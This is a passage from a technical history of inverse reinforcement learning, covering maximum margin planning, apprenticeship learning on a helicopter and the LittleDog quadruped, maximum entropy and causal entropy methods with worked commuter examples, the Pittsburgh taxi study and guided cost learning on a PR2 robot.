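"Maximum Margin Planning" also contrasts its method with Abbeel and Ng's. Their feature matching assumes that the expert acts nearly optimally in some MDP and that the learner can match the expert's features in that MDP. Maximum margin planning takes demonstrations from several maps, with different starts and goals, and aims to produce the right paths on new maps. It does not assume that the expert has a reward function. In effect, it aims for a limited kind of transfer, in which the map changes but the features keep their meaning, rather than recovery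 of the expert's reward.

The experiments tested that kind of transfer. Ratliff and colleagues trained the system on colours from a satellite image and a single path that kept to the road, and its planner then followed roads in a separate region. When they trained it on a single path that stayed among trees for concealment, the planner chose paths among trees in the separate region too. With laser data from a helicopter survey, the learned paths on new ground kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass, even where they differed from the expert's.

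Two alternatives to maximum margin planning did worse on the laser data. The first, a classifier that predicted the expert's next move, was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, which is the weakness of behavioural cloning again. In the second, a trainer labelled regions as low, medium or high cost after seeing the cost maps that maximum margin planning had found. The resulting maps looked sensible but led to much worse paths, evidently because they got the trade-offs wrong.

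### A helicopter, a car and a quadruped

Meanwhile, researchers at Stanford were applying apprenticeship learning to robots. The term covered several methods, and a robot could learn from a pilot without learning a reward function.

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) learned the dynamics of a competition model helicopter, weighing about 6 kilograms, from a human pilot's flights. Five minutes of data were enough for flips and rolls. The reward had 24 features, including squared errors in position and speed and squared changes in the controls. They first tried to find the weights with the 2004 algorithm, but the weights it produced along the way were often unsafe to fly, perhaps because each round of the algorithm rewards whatever the learner currently lacks. They then chose the weights by hand, using the algorithm's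 idea of comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most. For example, when the helicopter's first real flips oscillated and the pilot's did not, they raised the penalty on changes in the controls.

The helicopter was the first to complete a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel autonomously. In the tail-in funnel, it flew sideways around a circle with a 5-metre radius, keeping its tail pointed at the centre. Its typical position error over twelve circuits was 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits at most.

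The later flights relied even less on an inferred reward. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, had the pilot fly each manoeuvre about ten times and kept roughly the best five attempts. They treated each attempt as a noisy copy of one intended trajectory, stretched or compressed in time. Their algorithm alternated between aligning the attempts and estimating the intended trajectory. They also used the aligned attempts to correct the general dynamics model, because its errors could reach three times the acceleration of gravity in aggressive manoeuvres.

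The team chose by hand a reward that penalised departures from the learned trajectory. Many different choices worked, probably because the trajectory was already close to one that the helicopter could fly. The team could teach a new manoeuvre in under an hour, and the helicopter flew whole airshows at least as well as the pilot. These flights are strong evidence for learning from demonstrations, but they provide little evidence about inferring rewards, because a reward for following one trajectory doesn't capture why the pilot flew it.

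A planner for a car has to trade off several costs. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrated trajectories to learn the reward weights that set these trade-offs. They applied the method to a robotic car and reported that it found good trade-offs automatically.

The clearest robotic success for a learned reward in these years was on LittleDog, a four-legged robot. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (2007), Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught it to cross rough terrain. Even an expert would struggle to choose every foothold across a board of rocks, so the expert instead drew a path for the robot's body and separately corrected individual footsteps by pointing to a better spot nearby.

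Both kinds of advice constrained the same weights. A corrected footstep means that the chosen spot has a higher reward than every other spot within reach. A body path means that the expert's route has a higher total reward than other routes, where the reward of a body position is the average over the footholds around it. Kolter and colleagues solved for weights that satisfied both sets of constraints as well as possible. The advice consisted of one path and 20 footsteps on an easy board, and took about 10 minutes to collect. They then ran the robot on that board and on a much harder one, with these crossing times:

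| Advice used | Training board | Harder test board |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 s | 35.3 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 s | 45.7 s |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.3 s | fell |

The learned weights were still useful on terrain the expert had never given advice about. Several weeks of earlier hand-tuning had produced nothing significantly better.

Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, used learned costs of this kind in official tests run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The teams knew the types of board but could not develop their software on the test boards themselves. Stanford's robot was the fastest of six teams' robots in the second phase, averaging 6.3 centimetres per second, and the second fastest in the third. These speeds also depend on the rest of the system, including its gaits and how it recovers from slips, so the comparison with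 no advice is better evidence for the reward itself. Both the official tests and that comparison used the same robot and changed only the ground.

### When no reward makes the expert optimal

Maximum margin planning works best when some set of weights makes the demonstrated path optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that often no such weights exist. The demonstrator may make mistakes or care about something the features leave out.

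For example, a commuter might have three routes to work, with lengths 1, 2 and 3. Over ten days, she takes the shortest five times, the middle one three times and the longest twice. If length is the reward function's only feature, a negative weight makes the shortest route optimal every day, and a positive weight makes the longest optimal. Her mix of routes is optimal only if the weight is zero, which makes every other mix equally good.

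Feature matching has a different problem, because many mixtures of routes can have the same average length. The commuter's average route length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. A learner could match it by taking the shortest route on 65% of days and the longest on the rest, or by taking the shortest on 30% of days and the middle one on 70%. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies equally to both mixtures, although each omits a route that the commuter uses.

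### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues chose among the matching distributions with a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957: take the one with the greatest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories ζ is

H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ).

Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Maximising it adds as little preference among trajectories as the features allow. The commuter's two mixtures above have entropies of 0.65 and 0.61, while the highest-entropy distribution with an average length of 1.7 reaches 1.03.

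The form of that distribution follows from a short calculation. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a trajectory and f̃ the expert's average totals. We want to maximise H(P) subject to two conditions, that Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and that the probabilities add up to 1. Introduce a multiplier for each condition, θ for the features and ν for the total:

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + ν(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

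Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + ν = 0.

So log P(ζ) equals θ · f(ζ) plus a constant, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ)), summed over all trajectories.

The multipliers θ serve as reward weights, and θ · f(ζ) is the trajectory's total reward. The partition function Z normalizes the exponentiated rewards into probabilities. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

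If the weight on length is −1, the commuter's routes have costs of 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻³ = 0.050 add up to Z = 0.553, and dividing each by Z gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the weight to −2 would raise the shortest route's probability to 0.87, so the size of the weight now measures how consistently the commuter chooses short routes. Perfectly optimal demonstrations contain no information about this scale.

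To learn θ, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability of a demonstration is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ).

The gradient of the first term is f̃. For the second, differentiating log Z gives Σ exp(θ · f(ζ)) f(ζ) / Z, which is Σ P(ζ) f(ζ), the average features that the model predicts. Hence

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

the expert's features minus the expected features. If the expert has more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

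At a weight of −1, the model predicts an average length of 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.09 × 3, about 1.42. The commuter's average is 1.7, so the gradient is +0.28 and the penalty on length should shrink. The updates converge to a weight of −0.47. The model then assigns the routes probabilities of 0.495, 0.310 and 0.195, close to her actual frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The gradient is zero exactly when the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds. When the dynamics are deterministic, the likelihood also has no local maxima below the global one where an optimiser could get stuck. Sampling from P imitates the commuter, including her detours, while optimising the learned reward sends her by the shortest route every day. The shortest route is an improvement if her detours were mistakes, but not if she took the longest route to pass a bakery she likes, because the model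 then treats a preference as noise.

### Summing over every route

The partition function is hard to compute because it sums over every route, and even a road with twenty successive forks has about a million routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination. For each state s, let Z(s) be the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from s to the destination. If action a leads from s to s′, the routes that begin with a contribute exp(r(s)) Z(s′), and Z(s) is the sum of these contributions over all actions. The probability of each action is its share of Z(s). A forward pass then starts with all the probability at the origin, spreads it according to these shares, and adds up the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected features in the gradient.

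Earlier probabilistic methods had assigned each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*), which reflects only the best continuation of that action. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turn, this action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the third route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The backward pass gives the shared turn twice the weight because it leads to two routes, so each route gets a third. In the action-based model, the most rewarding behaviour also may not be the most probable.

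### The Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, each treated as a state. The 22 features counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by type. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. They used a single set of weights for all destinations.

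Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and end points. The table shows the average share of the distance predicted correctly and the share of trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted correctly. For the two models that produce probabilities, it also shows the average log-probability of the real route.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log-probability |
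|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

All the improvements were statistically significant, though the lead over the best baseline was only about one percentage point of distance. The difference in log-probability is more impressive. With natural logarithms, it means the maximum entropy model gave a typical route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did. Some of this difference may come from a shortcut, since Ziebart and colleagues considered only reasonably good routes when fitting their model.

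With route probabilities, Bayes' rule also gives the likely destination of a trip in progress. For example, a taxi heading west is unlikely to be going to any of three destinations in the east, because the part of the route already driven would be a very inefficient start. The study shows that one reward can transfer across goals, predicting trips to many different destinations. But the training and test trips were on the same road network, and the task was only to predict what drivers did, so no one used the learned reward to choose routes to drive.

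### Random dynamics and causal entropy

In the taxi study, turning left at a given intersection always led to the same street, but a robot's actions often have random outcomes. The 2008 method handles these only approximately. It multiplies the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of the random outcomes along it, which makes the model assign too much probability to risky actions.

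Suppose the commuter can take a bridge, which costs 2, or a ferry, which costs nothing if a boat is waiting and 6 if she has just missed one. The two ferry outcomes are equally likely, so the ferry costs 3 on average. The bridge gets a weight of e⁻² = 0.135. The ferry gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻⁶ = 0.501, almost all of it from the case where a boat is waiting. The model therefore predicts that she will take the ferry 79% of the time, although the ferry costs more on average. Fitting this model to a sensible commuter's choices would distort the learned reward.

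Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by taking account of what the demonstrator knows at each moment. She cannot see whether a boat is waiting until she has chosen, so the outcome must not influence the choice. They maximise the causal entropy, which is the sum over time steps of the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions so far:

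H(A‖S) = Σ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The policy that maximises it while matching the expert's features satisfies three equations, written here without a discount factor:

- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
- V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the usual equations for an optimal policy, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. Engineers call this a "soft" maximum because it is close to the largest value when one action is much better than the rest. The average over random outcomes now comes before the exponential. The bridge has Q = −2 and the ferry Q = −3, so the model gives the ferry a probability of 27%. The gradient is still the expert's features minus the expected features.

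*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the difference by splitting the entropy of whole trajectories into two parts, one from the environment's randomness and one from the agent's choices, which is the causal entropy. Maximising the total gives the policy credit for randomness that the agent did not choose, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that the policy may then lead the agent to the most unpredictable states. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when the dynamics are deterministic, because the environment's part is then zero, so the taxi results are unaffected.

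Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that their distribution has the smallest worst-case log-loss among all predictors given only the dynamics and the expert's average features. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), developed the principle into a general technique for control and games. The principle is still used, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

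Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared maximum causal entropy with maximum margin planning on a simulated helicopter, using imperfect demonstrations. They took an optimal controller for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five short flights. They learned a cost function from these flights by each method, computed the optimal controller for each learned cost, and scored both controllers by the true cost. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller did better than the demonstrations. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as them here because the cost is quadratic and the learner matches the corresponding averages. A learned reward could therefore improve on its demonstrator, at least in a simulator whose dynamics had not changed and with features of exactly the right form.

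### Features, dynamics and planning

All these results relied on hand-made features. The taxi study used 22, the helicopter's reward used 24 and the later LittleDog system used 25, and the learner could not learn any preference that these features did not capture. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, made an early attempt to relax this limit. Their extension of maximum margin planning trains simple classifiers or regressions and adds them to the cost function as new features. They applied it to outdoor vehicles and legged robots.

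These methods also required a model of the dynamics before they could infer a reward function. A road map was enough for taxis, but the helicopter team had to build a model from flight data. LittleDog had scanned models of its terrain and a motion-capture system that tracked its body, both of which are rare outside laboratories.

Finally, each update of the weights requires solving a full planning problem, to find the best path under the current costs or to compute the expected features. This is quick on a map. Kolter and Ng's route planner took about five seconds for a million states. But dividing the range of each joint of a seven-jointed arm into 100 positions gives 10¹⁴ states, even without velocities, and at the same speed a single update would take about 16 years. Problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs can be solved quickly and exactly, as in the helicopter simulation, but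 contact with objects makes the dynamics nonlinear. In 2016, guided cost learning instead estimated the partition function from sampled trajectories.

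## Guided cost learning (2016)

By 2016, researchers had found ways around each of these obstacles, but not all of them at once. Some had replaced the weighted sum of features with a more flexible reward, while others had learned rewards without a model of the dynamics or a planner. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) did both, and used their method on a robot arm by controlling its motor torques.

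### Flexible rewards on small maps

A weighted sum of features cannot represent a preference that depends on a combination of them. For example, a driver who slows down only near police cars has no fixed preference for or against speed. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced a method that learns such rewards with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes states with similar features have similar rewards. The method also learns which features matter. On a simulated highway with police, it did only modestly better than earlier methods on the roads where it had learned the reward, but much better on new, randomly generated roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that worked on the training roads without using the right features. The Gaussian process method still needed known dynamics, and part of its computation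 grew with the cube of the number of points it used to describe the reward.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represented the reward with a neural network instead. They computed the difference between the expert's visits to each state and the model's expected visits, then backpropagated it to update the network's parameters. In one test, every cell of a grid was red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood were blue, and negative if exactly five were. The network learned this rule well, while the Gaussian process struggled because similar neighbourhoods can have opposite rewards. On an easier grid, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well. That grid had only 1,024 cells, and the algorithm still solved a full planning problem at every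 update. *Watch This* (2016) applied the same approach to path planning in urban environments.

### Rewards without a model

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a dynamics model. They recorded trajectories under a fixed policy, such as one that picks actions at random, and reweighted them to estimate what the learned reward predicts. Each weight is a ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under two distributions with the same dynamics, so the transition probabilities cancel and only the action probabilities, which the engineer knows, remain. In a simulation of a toy where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, the learned reward led to a 100% success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories. But the reward was a weighted sum of 290 features, including whether the ball was in the cup.

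Random actions seldom come near success in a harder task, so Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, sampled trajectories around the demonstrations instead to learn costs for grasping and manipulation. As Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson explain in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, they treated every sampled trajectory as worse than the demonstration it was sampled around, and looked for weights that separate the two. A demonstration therefore only has to be better than its close neighbours.

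Neither method changed its samples as the reward improved. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011) instead computed the best trajectory under the current cost after each round and added it to the samples. Its results were preliminary, from a simulated point mass with one demonstration, and the method relied on known dynamics and hand-made features.

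### The sampled objective

Guided cost learning starts from the maximum entropy model, written with costs instead of rewards. A trajectory ζ has probability exp(−c(ζ)) / Z, where c(ζ) is its total cost and Z is the partition function. The cost comes from a neural network with parameters θ. Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the N demonstrations:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ c(ζᵢ) + log Z

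The first term only requires running the network on the demonstrations. To estimate Z, the method draws M trajectories from a distribution q and gives each one a weight:

wⱼ = exp(−c(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ), and Z ≈ (1/M) Σ wⱼ

This technique, called importance sampling, divides by q(ζⱼ) to correct for q producing some trajectories more often than others. If q produces one trajectory twice as often as another, each copy of it counts half as much. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals Z for any q that can produce every trajectory.

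Differentiating L, with the estimate in place of Z, gives the gradient:

∇L = (1/N) Σ ∇c(ζᵢ) − Σ (wⱼ / W) ∇c(ζⱼ), where W = Σ wⱼ

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, especially those with large weights. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, ∇c(ζ) is the list of a trajectory's feature totals, and the gradient is again the expert's features minus the expected features.

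### Why the sampling distribution matters

Suppose a task has 1,000 possible trajectories, of which one has cost 0 and the others cost 10 each. Then Z is 1 + 999 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 1.045, and nearly all of it comes from the zero-cost trajectory. An engineer who draws 100 trajectories uniformly at random has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing that trajectory. Every sample then has a weight of 1,000 × e⁻¹⁰, so the estimate of Z is 0.045, which is 23 times too low. If the samples include the zero-cost trajectory once, the estimate is about 10, which is nearly ten times too high. These errors average out over many repeated estimates, but almost every individual estimate is wrong by a large factor.

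These errors also distort the gradient. If the expert demonstrated the low-cost trajectory, the model already gives it a probability of 96%, so the correct update would hardly change its cost. But if the samples miss it, the second term of the gradient contains nothing to offset the first, and training keeps lowering its cost. If the low-cost trajectory is instead one that no expert would choose, and the samples miss it, nothing in the gradient directly raises its cost. A policy later trained on this cost may well learn to follow that trajectory.

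Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the sampling distribution from the target. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the same threshold in work on rare events. In the example above, D is about 6.4, so the engineer needs roughly 620 uniform samples.

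Robots can require many more runs, because the divergence adds up over a trajectory. If the sampler diverges from the target by only 0.1 at each of 100 time steps, D is 10 and the engineer needs about 22,000 runs.

A better sampler makes the estimate of Z much more accurate. If it picks the low-cost trajectory half the time and one of the others at random otherwise, 100 samples give a typical error of 9%. The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to exp(−c(ζ)). Every weight then equals Z, so one sample is enough. But the robot can draw such samples only if it already has a good policy for the current cost, and finding one is the hard planning problem that the method was supposed to avoid.

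### Improving the cost and the controller together

Finn, Levine and Abbeel's solution was to improve the policy a little at a time and use its own runs as the samples. Earlier methods solved for a policy inside each step of cost learning, whereas guided cost learning updates the cost inside each step of policy learning:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one fitted to the demonstrations.
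2. Run the robot with the current controller a few times and record the trajectories.
3. Add them to all the trajectories recorded so far, and update the cost network.
4. Use the latest runs to improve the controller under the new cost.
5. Go back to step 2. At the end, return both the cost and the controller.

Step 4 uses a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. At each time step, the controller sets the motor torques using a separate linear function of the state, plus Gaussian noise. The robot's true dynamics are unknown and nonlinear, but a linear approximation may be good enough near the trajectories it has just followed. The method fits one approximation for each time step by regression on the latest runs. Given linear dynamics, it can then compute an improved controller with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering.

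This regression needs more data than a few runs provide. In the peg insertion task below, the state has 26 dimensions and the arm has seven motors, so each equation has at least 33 coefficients, but the robot made only five runs per round. The method therefore first fits a rough model to the data from all time steps and rounds, and uses it as a starting point for each regression.

The linear approximation is unreliable far from the recorded trajectories, so the method limits how much the controller can change in one round. It keeps the KL divergence between the new and old trajectory distributions below a threshold. This also prevents the controller from being optimized too far for an early cost function that may be badly wrong. The threshold adapts to how well the linear model predicted the last improvement in cost. Since the cost function changes between rounds, Finn and colleagues measured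 both the predicted and the actual improvement with the previous round's cost.

The controller also has to keep some randomness if it is to be a good sampler. In step 4, the method can minimise the expected cost minus the entropy of the trajectory distribution:

E[c(ζ)] − H(q)

Adding log Z, which doesn't depend on q, turns this expression into the KL divergence between q and exp(−c(ζ)) / Z. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so minimizing it moves the controller towards the ideal sampler. Without the entropy term, the controller would converge on the lowest-cost trajectory and stop exploring the others.

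The same combination has since spread beyond robotics. *rePIRL* (2026) trains a policy and a reward function together for language-model reasoning, and estimates the partition function from the policy's samples.

### Old runs and demonstrations as samples

Robot runs are slow to collect, so the method keeps those from earlier rounds, even though they came from different controllers. To weight each run, Finn and colleagues divide by its average density over all the controllers, which they call a fusion distribution. If they divided only by the density under the controller that produced the run, a single unlikely run could dominate the estimate. For example, suppose a trajectory had a density of 0.001 under the first controller, which produced it, and 0.5 under the second. Dividing by 0.001 would multiply its weight by 1,000, while dividing by the average, about 0.25, multiplies it by only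 about 4.

They also add the demonstrations to the samples. In training, each update uses a small random batch of demonstrations and robot runs, and without this addition the objective often fell without limit. A case with one demonstration of cost c and one sample of cost C shows why. If all densities are 1 and only the sample enters the estimate of Z, the objective is

c + log exp(−C) = c − C.

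Training can make this as negative as it likes by lowering c and raising C forever. If the demonstration also enters the estimate, the objective becomes

c + log ½(exp(−c) + exp(−C)) = log ½(1 + exp(c − C)),

which can never fall below log ½. Once the demonstration is much cheaper than the sample, there is almost nothing left to gain.

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano, et al., 2016) gives a more general reason for adding the demonstrations to the samples. The estimate of Z is very unstable if the sampler misses low-cost trajectories. Training gives the demonstrations low cost, so including them guarantees that the samples cover at least the region around them.

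The method needs each demonstration's probability density to weight it, but the distribution of a human expert's demonstrations is unknown. *Guided Cost Learning* assumes that all the demonstrations come from one Gaussian distribution and estimates its mean and variance from the data.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel checked these choices on a simulated point mass. They drew 40 demonstrations from four known distributions, each starting in a different place and ending at the origin, and measured the KL divergence between the learned trajectories and the true ones. Summed over 100 time steps, the divergence was 230.66 when they weighted the demonstrations by their true densities and 272.71 when they used estimated densities. Without the importance weights, the learned trajectories had about the right average but varied too much around it, and without the entropy term they did not vary at all.

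The test is good evidence that the weights and the entropy term are both necessary, contrary to earlier suggestions that the weights could be dropped. It is weaker evidence that the method recovers the true distribution. Finn and colleagues describe the result as very close, but a divergence of 230.66 is about 2.3 per time step. Two one-dimensional bell curves of equal width have that divergence when their centres are about two standard deviations apart. Finn and colleagues also compared trajectories, not cost functions, so the experiment tested trajectory matching more directly than cost recovery.

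### The cost network and its regularisers

The cost function in the experiments has the form

c(x, u) = ‖Ay + b‖² + w‖u‖²,

where x is the state, u is the list of motor torques, and y is a list of features that a neural network computes from x. Training sets A, b and the network's parameters, while w is fixed. At the start, the network simply passes the state through unchanged, so the initial cost is quadratic in the state. Finn and colleagues found that starting from this simple function made the learned costs generalise better.

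These networks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. The largest learned from 20 demonstrations of 100 time steps each, so it had eight parameters for every demonstrated time step. Such a network can fit the demonstrations in many ways, and penalising large parameters, the usual remedy, helps little because some parameters affect the cost far more than others. Finn and colleagues therefore added two penalties on the cost itself.

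The first penalises changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory:

Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

This penalty is zero if the cost falls steadily, from 5 to 4 to 3 to 2, but 32 if it goes 5, 5, 1, 1. A cost with a sudden drop gives a learner no sign of progress until it reaches the drop, so a smooth cost is easier to optimise again later.

The other penalty applies only to demonstrations, and discourages the cost from rising over time:

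Σ max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)²

It suits tasks where the goal is to reach a final state and a good demonstration makes steady progress toward it. Finn and colleagues say that it encourages the cost to decrease strictly, but their printed formula does not penalize increases of up to 1 per step.

Guided Cost Learning tested both penalties in simulation by removing one at a time. The smoothness penalty improved the results significantly in all four settings, and without it the arm failed to put a peg into a hole. The penalty on rising costs helped in three of the four. Among the many possible costs, however, both penalties favour one that measures progress along the demonstrated motion. Such a cost can be easy to optimise near the demonstrations but guide the robot poorly elsewhere.

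### Navigation, reaching and peg insertion

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, the methods of Boularias and Kalakrishnan respectively. To their knowledge, these were the only earlier methods that could handle unknown dynamics. They gave both of them neural network costs too, so the main difference was in how each method chose its samples. All three tasks ran in a physics simulator:

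- Navigation: a point moves around obstacles in two dimensions. The dynamics are linear and the state has four dimensions, but the cost function is complicated. Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, had used a similar task.
- Reaching: an arm with three links reaches for a target in two dimensions, with obstacles in the way.
- Peg insertion: an arm with seven joints puts a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep, setting the torque of each joint 20 times a second.

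The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known cost. For the peg task, this cost was wd² + v log(d² + α), where d is the distance of two points on the peg from their targets and the other symbols are constants. The squared term is almost flat near the target, so on its own it barely penalises an error of a few millimetres, but the logarithm drops steeply there. A cost that is quadratic in the state cannot represent this shape exactly.

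Finn and colleagues ran each method in four test conditions and averaged over four runs in each. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than the other two methods. More samples generally did not help the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same distribution as the first ones. If samples from that distribution rarely include a nearly inserted peg, drawing more of them adds little information about how to finish the insertion.

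This is a convincing case for adapting the samples. It does not show that the learned cost transfers, because each method collected its samples in the same condition it was tested in.

### Plates and almonds

The physical robot experiments did include such a test. Finn and colleagues used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and controlled the seven joints of one arm. They collected 20 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the arm by hand.

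In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a specific slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had tried a hand-written cost, but the resulting motion was so aggressive that it cracked a plate. For guided cost learning, they demonstrated the task at nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack and ran the algorithm at a tenth position among them. The cost network received the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

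In the second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another. Its only information about the target cup came from a camera. A separate network, an autoencoder trained without labels on 3,000 images from the demonstrations, reduced each image to a few feature points. The cost network received these points along with the gripper's position and velocity. In each trial, Finn and colleagues put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and measured the percentage that landed in the target cup. They averaged the results over two positions of the target cup.

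They evaluated guided cost learning on new positions in two ways. First, they ran the controller that the algorithm had trained together with the cost. Second, they froze the learned cost and trained a new controller on it for the new position, which is called re-optimisation. The table gives the success rate for the dish task and the share of almonds in the target cup for the pouring task.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller trained with the cost | Re-optimised cost |
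|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the state | 0% | 0% | – |

On average, 84.7% means that about 13 of the 15 almonds landed in the cup, and 34% means about 5. The quadratic cost failed, which shows that pouring needed a more flexible function. Relative entropy IRL learned from a similar number of robot runs, so the comparison with it again supports using adaptive samples.

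The re-optimisation results test how well the learned cost transfers. In the dish task, a frozen cost was enough to train new controllers that worked, but the test was mild because the cost network's input was already relative to the target, so moving the target changed the inputs very little. In pouring, the network had to extract the cup's position from visual features, and performance fell by more than half when the controller was trained on the frozen cost alone. In both tasks only the target moved, while the robot and its dynamics stayed the same.

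### Keeping the policy and discarding the cost

Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, so they are hard to re-optimise from scratch in new conditions. None of the earlier sample-based methods they tried found good global costs for these tasks either.

They attribute this to the demonstrations covering only a small part of the ways a task can vary. When cost learning continues in the new position, the robot's own runs there supply some of the missing information. If the controller finds a low-cost but useless motion, such as tipping the almonds out beside the cup, the next update raises the cost of that motion. If the cost is frozen, such errors are not corrected, and a new controller can exploit any it finds.

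They therefore suggest "retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function" when the task is hard. This is a reasonable way to get a robot to pour almonds, but it gives up much of the original reason for learning a reward, because the controller is tuned to one cup position. The engineer has to keep the demonstrations and rerun the whole algorithm for each new position, which took 75 robot runs for one position and 130 for the other. At five seconds a run, that is between 6 and 11 minutes of motion, not counting the time to refill the cup. Finn and colleagues proposed training on one new position after another until the data covered enough of the task to learn a cost function that works everywhere, but left this for future work.

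They also tried to learn the cost directly from camera pixels, without the autoencoder, and failed. The problem was too underdetermined, and they thought it would need penalties designed for images. Demonstration images tend to look very different from images of the robot working alone, especially when a person moves the arm by hand. A flexible network could lower the cost of every demonstration just by detecting the person, much as Christiano's imagined classifier rewards collecting stars. The robot cannot make a person appear in the picture, so this cost would not help it learn to pour.

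## Reward learning as a contest between a policy and a classifier (2016)

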